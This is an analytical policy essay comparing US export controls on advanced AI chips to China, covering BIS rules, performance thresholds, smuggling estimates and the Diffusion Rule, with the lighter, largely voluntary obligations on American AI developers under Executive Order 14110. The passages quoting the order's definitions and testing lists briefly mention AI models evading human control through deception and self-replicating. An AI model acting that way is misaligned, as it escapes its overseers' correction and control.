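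Export policy was no more settled. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick stalled each time. On 16 November BIS released its rule on remote access to chips, with an unusual note that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) linked the move to divisions within the administration over Nvidia's sales. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed Lutnick to act on diversion, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

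## The view that chip controls and domestic rules should not be compared

A third view in the debate over whether 2025 was a break holds that chip licences and reporting duties for developers do not belong on one scale of strictness, though most arguments in that debate assume they do. American officials cannot question the staff of a Chinese military laboratory, and no American court can order it to stop, so officials have to act before the chip leaves the country. An American developer remains under American jurisdiction, where agencies can demand its records, people it harms can sue, and Congress can pass a law later. A government that is unsure how dangerous new models are can therefore start by collecting information. On this view, any export-control system is stricter abroad than at home, and the difference does not show that Biden went easy on American companies.

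Chip controls and domestic AI rules can be compared for strictness even if they serve different purposes. A hospital has good reason to guard its morphine more closely than its bandages, and an observer can still compare the security of each. The difference in purpose is therefore best treated as an explanation of the gap in strictness, and that explanation depends on what the purposes were.

### What officials said the chip controls were for

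The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its October 2022 rule that it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence work and surveillance. It said it could not simply screen out military buyers because China, under its strategy of military-civil fusion, works to remove the barriers between civilian research and its defence industry, which makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons. Earlier limits on Americans' work for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the American knew about the forbidden use. The new rule required a licence for helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips even when nobody could determine what the chips were for.

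Inspection was also difficult because it depended on foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officials abroad on *end-use checks*, to confirm that a buyer is genuine and is using the goods as promised, but it needs the host government's cooperation. On the day it announced the chip rules, BIS also set a 60-day deadline for that cooperation. If a government's inaction blocked a check past the deadline, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, and after a further 60-day process it could move the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. A foreign government cannot delay an American agency's questions to a company in California, and this difference is the best evidence for the third view.

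Biden's officials had alternatives to refusal, but they refused by default because they distrusted those alternatives. The same rule let officials weigh applications for American- or allied-owned chip factories in China case by case, based on the level of technology, the customers and the factory's plans for complying. Since January 2026, BIS has also considered H200 sales to Chinese buyers under a list of conditions.

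Jake Sullivan described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning that the government should restrict few technologies but guard those tightly. The controls, said Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, covered only "a narrow slice of technology" and were aimed at the few countries that want to challenge the United States militarily. Eighteen months later Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, called limits on dual-use exports "logical and uncontroversial" and set out four questions that officials asked before imposing one:

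1. Is the technology, or will it become, fundamental to national security?
2. Where does the United States have a lead that rivals will try hardest to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
3. Can rivals make a substitute or buy one elsewhere?
4. How many allies would join the control and keep to it?

The last three are about rivals and allies, and would be little help in deciding what an American developer should have to report. That supports the claim that chip controls and domestic rules served different purposes.

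The second question, however, is partly about staying ahead. When it revised the chip rules in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise cited the Export Control Reform Act's principle that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and wrote that it had tried not to undercut that leadership. If the chip controls were partly meant to preserve an American lead, light rules at home may have had the same purpose. The two would then be halves of one strategy, much as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe them, and comparing them would be reasonable. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument from different purposes.

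### Whether strictness followed the border

If jurisdiction explains the gap, the strictness of the rules should have depended on where the chips and the work were, not on the nationality of the people involved. Biden's rules mostly fit that pattern. Americans needed a licence to help advanced chip factories in China. Employers in the United States could show controlled chip technology to Chinese engineers working there without a licence, because the main October 2022 licence requirements did not cover such disclosures, known as deemed exports. Foreign customers who rented computing power from American cloud companies also got lighter treatment. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies only to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, even where shipping the chips to that customer would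 have required a licence.

Jurisdiction made a lighter rule for deemed exports possible, but officials chose the exemption partly for the sake of American companies. According to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of an inspector general's report, the agencies concluded that licensing could damage American companies' innovation and technological leadership. They also thought companies had their own incentive to control access. This is documentary support, for chips, for the recollection on ChinaTalk that officials had spared American business.

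### Encryption and machine tools

Encryption, an older dual-use good, fits well with the claim that every export-control system has such a gap. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* stated in January 2001 that "the only limits are on exports". For years the government generally did not allow exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time needed to try every key, and by January 1997 someone had cracked a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

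The export rules on encryption were also aimed at Americans. President Bill Clinton's administration wanted products with "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain, and the FBI wanted to monitor crime inside the United States. Officials made products with key recovery easier to export. The Congressional Research Service explained that the export rules also influenced what Americans could buy, because most companies did not want to build one version for Americans and another for everyone else. An export control can therefore also regulate the domestic market. The chip controls had less of this effect, because Nvidia built separate chips for China and kept selling its best ones at home.

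The Clinton administration announced a large relaxation of encryption export controls in September 1999, after industry had complained for years that foreign competitors were taking its customers. Some controls remain, though exporters can now send many products under a standing exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still justifies these controls by the harm that "persons abroad" could do with encryption.

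Machine tools were also controlled more strictly for export than for use at home, though the export licensing was much milder. A five-axis machine tool moves along three straight axes and two rotating ones at once, so it can cut a complicated shape without an operator stopping to reposition the metal. *Critical Technology Assessment* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for BIS, listed uses ranging from quiet submarine propellers and nuclear weapon parts to moulds for shoe soles. Exporters needed a licence except for sales to 31 mostly allied countries. The study treated machines used in the United States as ordinary industrial equipment. Its domestic concerns included imports and a shortage of skilled workers, and it proposed making government users and contractors more aware of the risk that hackers could steal designs from the machines.

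Between 2001 and 2007 BIS handled 217 export applications for these machines. It approved 184, refused three, and returned 30 without a decision, mostly because the applicant had supplied too little information. These figures are not directly comparable with those for chips to China, because they cover every destination that needed a licence and exporters may not have applied when they expected a refusal. But they show that an export licence requirement need not be close to a ban. The third view explains why Biden's rules were stricter abroad than at home, but a presumption of denial for a whole class of chips needs a further justification, which has to come from the military argument.

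### Nuclear material and pathogens

Some dangerous goods require a licence for both domestic use and export. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation *§ 70.3 License requirements* bars anyone from owning, possessing, using or transferring special nuclear material without a licence. This material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The section on scope applies the rules to "all persons in the United States", apart from a few listed exemptions. The NRC's *§ 110.5 Licensing requirements* also requires a licence for exports. A foreign buyer may still have a harder time getting the material than an American power company, but the American company needs a licence first and cannot simply file a report and proceed.

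Dangerous pathogens follow the same pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses their export under *Control Policy*, the part of its regulations that also covers encryption and AI chips. At home, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before holding listed germs and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress extended these rules from transfers to possession in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001. So a good can be lightly regulated at home for years and then move into the stricter group.

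One likely reason for the difference is who can do the damage. A machine tool is dangerous mainly when it helps a weapons programme, and thousands of factories have an innocent use for one. A single employee could do harm with a stolen vial or a few kilograms of plutonium, and few people have a reason to hold either. The nuclear field contains both kinds of goods. The government licenses nuclear material at home, but it controls the machines that could shape that material into weapon parts mainly when they are exported.

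### Where the most advanced AI models fit

By that reasoning, AI chips belong with machine tools, because they are general-purpose equipment and do harm only when someone runs a harmful program on them. Models are harder to place, and Biden's order made them sound more like pathogens. The White House defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or by evading human control through deception. The definition did not depend on where a model was built, and it covered models even if their developers had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

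Anyone who took that definition seriously had a reason to regulate American models, since a terrorist could misuse a model trained in California as easily as one trained in Shanghai. The order partly did so by requiring developers to report who owned their model weights and how they were secured, which is similar to what a laboratory reports when it registers to hold dangerous pathogens. But developers did not need permission to keep their models, as a laboratory must register to keep anthrax.

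There are good reasons to place models nearer to encryption. Millions of people use them for ordinary work, copies cross borders easily, and foreign developers make their own. The danger was also largely a forecast in October 2023, when no existing model had reached the reporting threshold. Collecting information first was a sensible way to find out whether the forecast was right. In one area, the order also directed officials to take steps towards firmer rules, by making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

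An "information first" approach works only if somebody acts on the information. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, before any general licensing or testing law had followed. Waiting is also riskier for AI models than for most products, because once strangers have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them as a regulator would recall a faulty car.

People who defend the comparison can point out that the same agency administered both sets of rules and used compute to decide what each covered. The export rules counted a chip's processing power, and the reporting rules counted the operations used in training. A shared measure proves little by itself, but in both cases officials chose compute because they treated large amounts of it as a warning sign of dangerous capabilities.

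The stated purposes also overlapped. Biden's order tied its reporting duty to "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure", and the October 2022 chip rule cited human rights abuses alongside weapons. A foreign army may still deserve stricter treatment than an American company, and the difficulty of inspecting buyers in China is a real reason for it. But Biden's officials described advanced AI as a security risk in both places, so it is fair to ask why an American developer only had to report work that a Chinese buyer would probably have been denied the chips to attempt.

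## How strict the Biden chip controls were on paper and in practice

Under Biden, a Chinese company's chance of getting American AI chips depended on the date, the type of chip and how the company tried to get it. BIS rewrote the rules several times between August 2022 and January 2025, often to close a gap that sellers had found in the previous version, but each version still left some useful chips legal to sell.

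### From private letters to a general rule

The restrictions began in late August 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent non-public "is-informed" letters to Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. Nvidia then told investors that it needed a licence to send its A100 chip and its upcoming successor, the H100, to China or Russia. The letters bound only those two companies, so a third could have sold China an equally fast chip without a licence. When BIS announced its first public chip rules on 7 October, it mentioned "company-specific restrictions placed in recent months" on AI chips but did not name the companies.

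The October rule closed that gap by controlling chips according to their performance, whoever designed them. From 21 October 2022, a seller needed a licence to send China any chip above the limits or any computer containing one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS also covered foreign-made chips, through a foreign direct product rule like the one Trump had used against Huawei. This mattered because Nvidia has its best chips made in Taiwan.

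The same rule restricted the supply of equipment and parts to factories in China that made processors of the "16 or 14 nanometre" generation or newer, or the more advanced kinds of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave almost no warning, and some of the equipment controls took effect on the day it announced them. When companies complained, it answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

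At first the new chip control covered mainland China and, under older anti-terrorism rules, Iran, Syria and North Korea. In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Macau because it thought chips could reach the mainland through it.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS rates a chip by its *total processing performance*:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

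Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying operations per second by bit length gives a similar score in either mode. The 2022 rule set the limit at 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. BIS uses the chip's highest score in any mode at its theoretical full speed, which it assumes is the highest speed given in the manufacturer's brochures.

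The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 4,992, just over the limit. The H100 scores 15,832, according to a Georgetown University estimate in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked*.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a high score and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed condition had a technical basis. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave the processors idle. But the condition also let Nvidia easily avoid the rule. The company cut the link speed of the A800 and H800 to 400 gigabytes a second and kept their scores above the limit.

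Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3, released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models. BIS had designed the link test to stop large-scale training, but it failed to do so.

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that BIS was closing the gap by dropping the link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control on their scores alone. BIS also added a measure of *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and left the buyer to connect them.

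Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, gives the new limits. The stricter category took in any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and any chip scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. The second figure looks arbitrary, but a chip about the size of the H100 that scored exactly 4,800 would have a density of roughly 5.9. A lower category took in two kinds of less dense chip:

- those scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6;
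- those scoring 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2.

A seller of chips in the lower category could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days while the government decided whether to allow the sale or require a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both parts of the lower category. Because BIS no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 links as fast as the H100's. Its memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory especially helps when running a finished model, because the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights as it produces an answer. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, and the score reflected only its weakness in training.

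| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule, for China | October 2023 rule, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

### More countries and more components

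The October 2023 revision also covered more countries. The presumption of denial now applied to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Exports to some other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also needed licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed those applications under a presumption of approval. It wanted a record of who was buying because it suspected that chips were passing through these countries to China.

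The bigger change for Chinese companies was to purchases through subsidiaries in other countries, which they could attempt under the 2022 rule. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS would refuse these licences by default.

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. China's Huawei could design its own processors but depended on foreign suppliers for this memory. BIS required licences to send it to China and other embargoed destinations, or to companies headquartered there, and applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned buyers. On the same day it put more chipmaking tools under control and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity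 List, so suppliers needed licences to sell them many ordinary American goods.

On 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the last measure, which covered contract factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Some Chinese designers had hidden what a chip was for or who would receive it, and BIS had relied on the factories to notice warning signs. The new rule required a factory to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless a designer that BIS trusted vouched for it, or an approved company confirmed that it had too few transistors to be one.

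### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced its most ambitious rule a week before Biden left office. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Sullivan as saying that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, while spreading American AI elsewhere. The rule required a licence to send the best chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers BIS trusted.

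AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an archive of AI laws, lists the United States and 18 other favoured destinations, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could receive chips there without a licence once they had signed a certificate on how they would use them. Licence applications for exports to China, Macau and the other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial.

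All other countries fell in between. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 of them. BIS would presume approval until a country's licensed imports reached a combined score of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, and then refuse. The law firm Perkins Coie puts this limit at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 100,000 for a country whose government gave the United States certain assurances. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, these countries could get better access, but not as much as the top group.

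The country cap was looser than it sounds, because several kinds of purchase did not count towards it. Each buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year under an exception for small orders. A company that BIS approved as a *national validated end user* had its own allowance in each country, starting at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rising to about 320,000 by 2027. An approved company could therefore have built a data centre with several times as many chips as the host country's cap allowed.

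American cloud companies could apply for a different status, the *universal validated end user*, which let them build in most of the world under a single approval. In return, they had to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the 19 favoured places, with no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed at most 70,000 in India, for example.

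The security conditions were also demanding. An approved operator had to:

- meet the government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services that handle unclassified data, with an outside audit every year;
- have no windows in the core server areas, and either guards patrolling at all hours or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes;
- refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services;
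- report its chips to BIS twice a year, site by site.

The operator also needed permission to train a model above the rule's size limit anywhere outside the favoured group.

The control on model weights applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That threshold would rise automatically as published models improved, because BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one. Companies from the favoured places could store their own controlled weights in a secure facility in Brazil, for example, but a licence application to send a copy to a Brazilian company would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS expressly did not restrict publication, so a developer refused that licence could still lawfully post its weights online for everyone, including users in China.

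Most of this was not in force when Biden left office on 20 January. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took legal effect on 13 January but gave exporters until 15 May to comply and operators until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies could use the new exceptions immediately. So for those four months the rule did more to ease trade than to restrict it, and BIS abandoned it before companies had to comply with its restrictions. The rule is good evidence of what Biden's officials wanted, but not of how strict American policy was while they were in charge.

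### What China could still buy or rent

The H20 was China's largest legal source of American AI chips at the end of Biden's term. The research group Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and Trump's ban on it in April 2025. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates these to about 220,000 H100s in computing power. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power by this measure, so China must have received about 1.5 million H20s. These figures include about three months after Biden left office, when his rules still governed the sales.

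A Chinese developer could also use better chips by renting them in data centres outside China. Epoch AI notes that this was generally legal as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a forbidden use. Renting made the 2023 ownership test easy to avoid. If a Chinese company wanted H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, its supplier needed a licence and would probably not get one, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence, install them nearby and rent them to the Chinese company over the internet.

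Biden's officials knew that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. When they revised the rules in October 2023, they asked for public comments on the risks of such rentals, and in the Diffusion Rule they warned cloud companies about helping foreign customers train the largest models. But renting was still generally legal when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026. Any estimate of China's access that counts only physical imports is therefore too low, though nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad under Biden.

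### How many chips smugglers brought in

Smuggling was probably modest in the first year, when Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It hoped that enforcement could hold the number to tens or hundreds. That same month BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800, which gave buyers a stronger reason to turn to smugglers.

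Later estimates are much higher. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same year is 169,000, with a 90% range from 66,000 to 440,000.

Epoch AI reached its figure by two routes:

1. It listed public cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, from indictments and press investigations, and discounted those that might be false or exaggerated. It then scaled up for cases nobody had found, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. It based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.
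2. It multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China in 2024, somewhere between 38 and 150, by what each might sell in a year, from about 200 chips to 12,000. It then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer.

It then blended the two results, giving more weight to the first. The detection rate is the weakest part, because a rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%, and the evidence cannot rule out either. Epoch AI also took its dealer numbers and sales volumes largely from CNAS, so the two organisations' similar figures are not fully independent.

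Still, chips were clearly smuggled on a large scale. The cases on Epoch AI's list range from a student with six A100s to the alleged diversion of about 80,000 chips by employees of the server maker Supermicro, at least partly after Biden left office. Selling banned American chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise them openly, and Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. C4ADS (2024), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched over 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies buying restricted Nvidia chips. Some of them were already on the Entity List for supporting China's military, and the controls were meant to stop exactly these buyers.

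CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled that year equals about 159,000 H100s, somewhat less than that of the H20s China imported legally up to April 2025. The ranges are too wide to say with confidence which source was larger. But smuggling alone does not explain the gap between the rules and the results, because BIS had also permitted H20 sales on a similar scale.

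### Refusals and enforcement

Nobody outside the government knows how many licence applications for AI chips the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused, which would be the obvious test of its presumption of denial. A company that commented on the 2022 rule asked BIS to include applications refused, still pending or returned without a decision in any licensing data it released. BIS replied that the law requires it to keep such information confidential, apart from some requests by Congress, unless release is in the national interest. BIS presumably refused most applications for the best chips, since Nvidia would probably not have designed three weaker ones for China if it could have got licences for the best ones.

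BIS did approve some trade with China. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) mentions that the agency considered requests for fast-track review and other authorisations in the weeks and months after the October 2022 rule. These approvals concerned chipmaking and supply chains, so they provide little evidence about whether a Chinese AI laboratory could get an H100.

Enforcement was the weakest part of the system. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year for licensing and enforcement across all dual-use exports. Epoch AI lists one smuggled order of about 2,000 chips that sold for $103 million. BIS relied heavily on companies to police their customers, and called corporate compliance "the keystone of effective controls". One commenter doubted that Washington could track chipmaking equipment after it reached China, because a Chinese factory might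 resell an entire production line to a military manufacturer. BIS answered that such transfers already needed its permission and that equipment makers usually keep staff on site. But Nvidia has no comparable presence in most of the data centres that use its chips, and a chip is much easier to move than a production line.

### The case that the rules went too far

Even so, many American companies thought the controls were too strict. Some told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule, and that other firms would give up lawful sales to be safe. Many supported the rule's aims but expected foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts so that their products would fall outside American law. They also objected that the United States had acted without its allies, whose companies could take the business. A member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products,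 including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, made a similar case against the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, warning that countries forced to choose between American and Chinese technology might choose China's. That objection is strongest for the roughly 120 countries in the middle group, which had done nothing to provoke a cap and could see that Britain and Japan had none.

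BIS defended the first rules as a "scalpel approach" and said the danger was too urgent to wait for allies. But it accepted some criticism, and in October 2023 it replaced a vague category of controlled products with a specific list and exempted most consumer chips.

Prices are better evidence than either side's assurances. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers could sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not have paid that much if Huawei or anyone else had offered an equally good chip in sufficient numbers, so Chinese suppliers had not filled the gap by 2024. The premium also suggests that the controls hurt Chinese developers even when smugglers evaded them, because the developers got less computing power for their money. But the same high prices reward any Chinese manufacturer that builds a substitute, so the companies' longer-term worry remains.

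### Where the word "ban" fits

Chinese buyers had almost no hope of a licence for the A100 and H100 from October 2022, or for the A800 and H800 from late 2023. In that sense "ban" is a fair description of the rule, but not of what China could obtain. Throughout the period Chinese companies could legally buy a weaker Nvidia chip and rent the better ones abroad, and by 2024 they could find smuggled ones without much trouble.

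Elsewhere the word fits only the other embargoed countries and overseas companies with a Chinese parent.

| Destination | Rule for the best AI chips when Biden left office | Is "ban" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Licence, presumption of denial | Nearly, for chips above the limits; no, for the H20 or rented computing power |
| Macau | The same, since January 2023 | As for the mainland |
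| Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries | Licence, presumption of denial, with separate sanctions on some | Nearly |
| Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Licence, presumption of denial, since November 2023 | Nearly, for buying; no, for renting |
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others in their group | Licence, presumption of approval, since November 2023; caps due in May 2025 | No |
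| Singapore, Israel and most other countries | No licence; licences and caps due in May 2025 | No |
| The 18 favoured allies and partners | No licence | No |

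## What American AI developers had to do under Biden

Developers in the United States could buy as many of the controlled chips as they could afford and train any model on them. Most of what the Biden administration asked of them was voluntary. The exception was a demand for information in Executive Order 14110, but only part of that demand is known to have reached companies.

### The promises of July 2023

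In July 2023 Biden invited seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They made eight commitments, which appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Four of them bear most directly on the development of powerful models. The companies promised to:

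- test major new models for dangers, using outside experts as well as their own staff, and check among other things whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself;
- let only employees who needed them handle unreleased model weights, and watch for theft by insiders;
- share information with governments and one another about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
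- publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limits and the safety tests they had run.

The other four covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways of marking AI-made images and sound, research on social harms such as bias, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It was unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, these promises did not cover a new model that was less powerful than a rival's existing one. The promise about weights covered only unreleased ones, so a company such as Meta, which let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, could continue to do so.

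Companies that broke their commitments faced no set consequence. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, conceded this but said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. Officials also admitted that some of the companies already did some of what they were promising. But all seven companies agreed for the first time to let outside experts test their systems before release, KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported.

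Biden's staff presented the promises as a step toward binding rules. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran the work on AI, called them "a bridge to where we need to go". The White House document described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress passed no such regulations while Biden was president, so the promises remained most of the government's policy on testing new models.

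### Testing by agreement

The next step was to let the government do some of the testing. After Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which writes measurement standards and technical guidance but does not regulate. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements that gave it access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

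The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The announcement described access and feedback but did not mention any power for the institute to delay a release or any duty for a company to take its advice. By the end of October the institute had finished testing one new model before release. The agreements also did not provide for public transparency about tests, the Congressional Research Service noted, so outsiders could not check what the institute found or whether the developer changed anything.

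Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models only in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All three released new models during 2024 without such an agreement, and the Biden administration announced no penalty for any of them. This is fairly good evidence that participation was voluntary and that the administration did not use Zients's "levers".

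On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that expanded the institute's role, making it the government's main contact with AI developers for tests before and after release. The tests covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two leading models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". DLA Piper (2024) also describes this testing as voluntary for the developers. The deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

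Under the memorandum, if testing led the institute or another agency to conclude that a model could be used to cause significant harm to the public, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. The developer would then decide what to do.

The memorandum's binding instructions applied to government bodies. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run classified tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks, the Energy Department had to do something similar for nuclear risks, and the institute had to report to the president at least once a year. A developer could decline to take part and withhold its models from all of these agencies.

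### What companies had to report

The compulsory part of Biden's policy was section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. An executive order of this kind gives instructions to officials. The White House text says that "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" certain reports, so companies had a duty only once Commerce acted on it. The reports had to cover:

1. any current or planned work on training a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general model that could pose a serious security risk, and how the company protected the training process from intruders;
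2. who owned and held the weights of such a model, and how the company guarded them;
3. how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer;
4. any very large computing cluster that a company or other organisation acquired, built or possessed, with its location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 required companies to provide the government with "information, reports, or records" on each of these subjects, but it does not appear to have required them to test their models. The third item is the easiest to misread on this point. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, says that the section "imposes AI model testing and reporting requirements".

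The order then used two different wordings for test results. Until NIST had written guidance on red-team testing, a company had to include only the results of tests it "has conducted" on four dangers:

- making biological weapons easier to obtain or use;
- finding and exploiting software flaws;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

Once the guidance existed, a company would report its model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". A government lawyer might have argued that this also required companies to test their models, since they could not report performance without measuring it. But the passage on the guidance directed NIST to write guidelines "to enable" developers to conduct tests, which suggests help more than an obligation.

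The stronger wording probably had little effect. The AI Safety Institute's guidance on dual-use foundation models was still a draft in July 2024, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, and the October memorandum gave the institute another 180 days to issue guidance on testing such models. The permanent reporting rule that BIS proposed in September used both wordings, and neither required companies to run tests.

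A drawback of this design was that companies that tested their models thoroughly had more bad news to report than those that barely tested them. But seven companies had publicly promised in July 2023 to test their models, and a developer with no results would have had to tell the government so. The compulsory report therefore gave some force to the voluntary promise, since officials could compare what companies had said in public with what they filed.

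### Who was above the thresholds

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had one exception. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A hundred data-centre chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach it in about twelve days at full speed. A well-funded university laboratory could do that, whereas only companies able to spend very large sums on computing could reach the general threshold.

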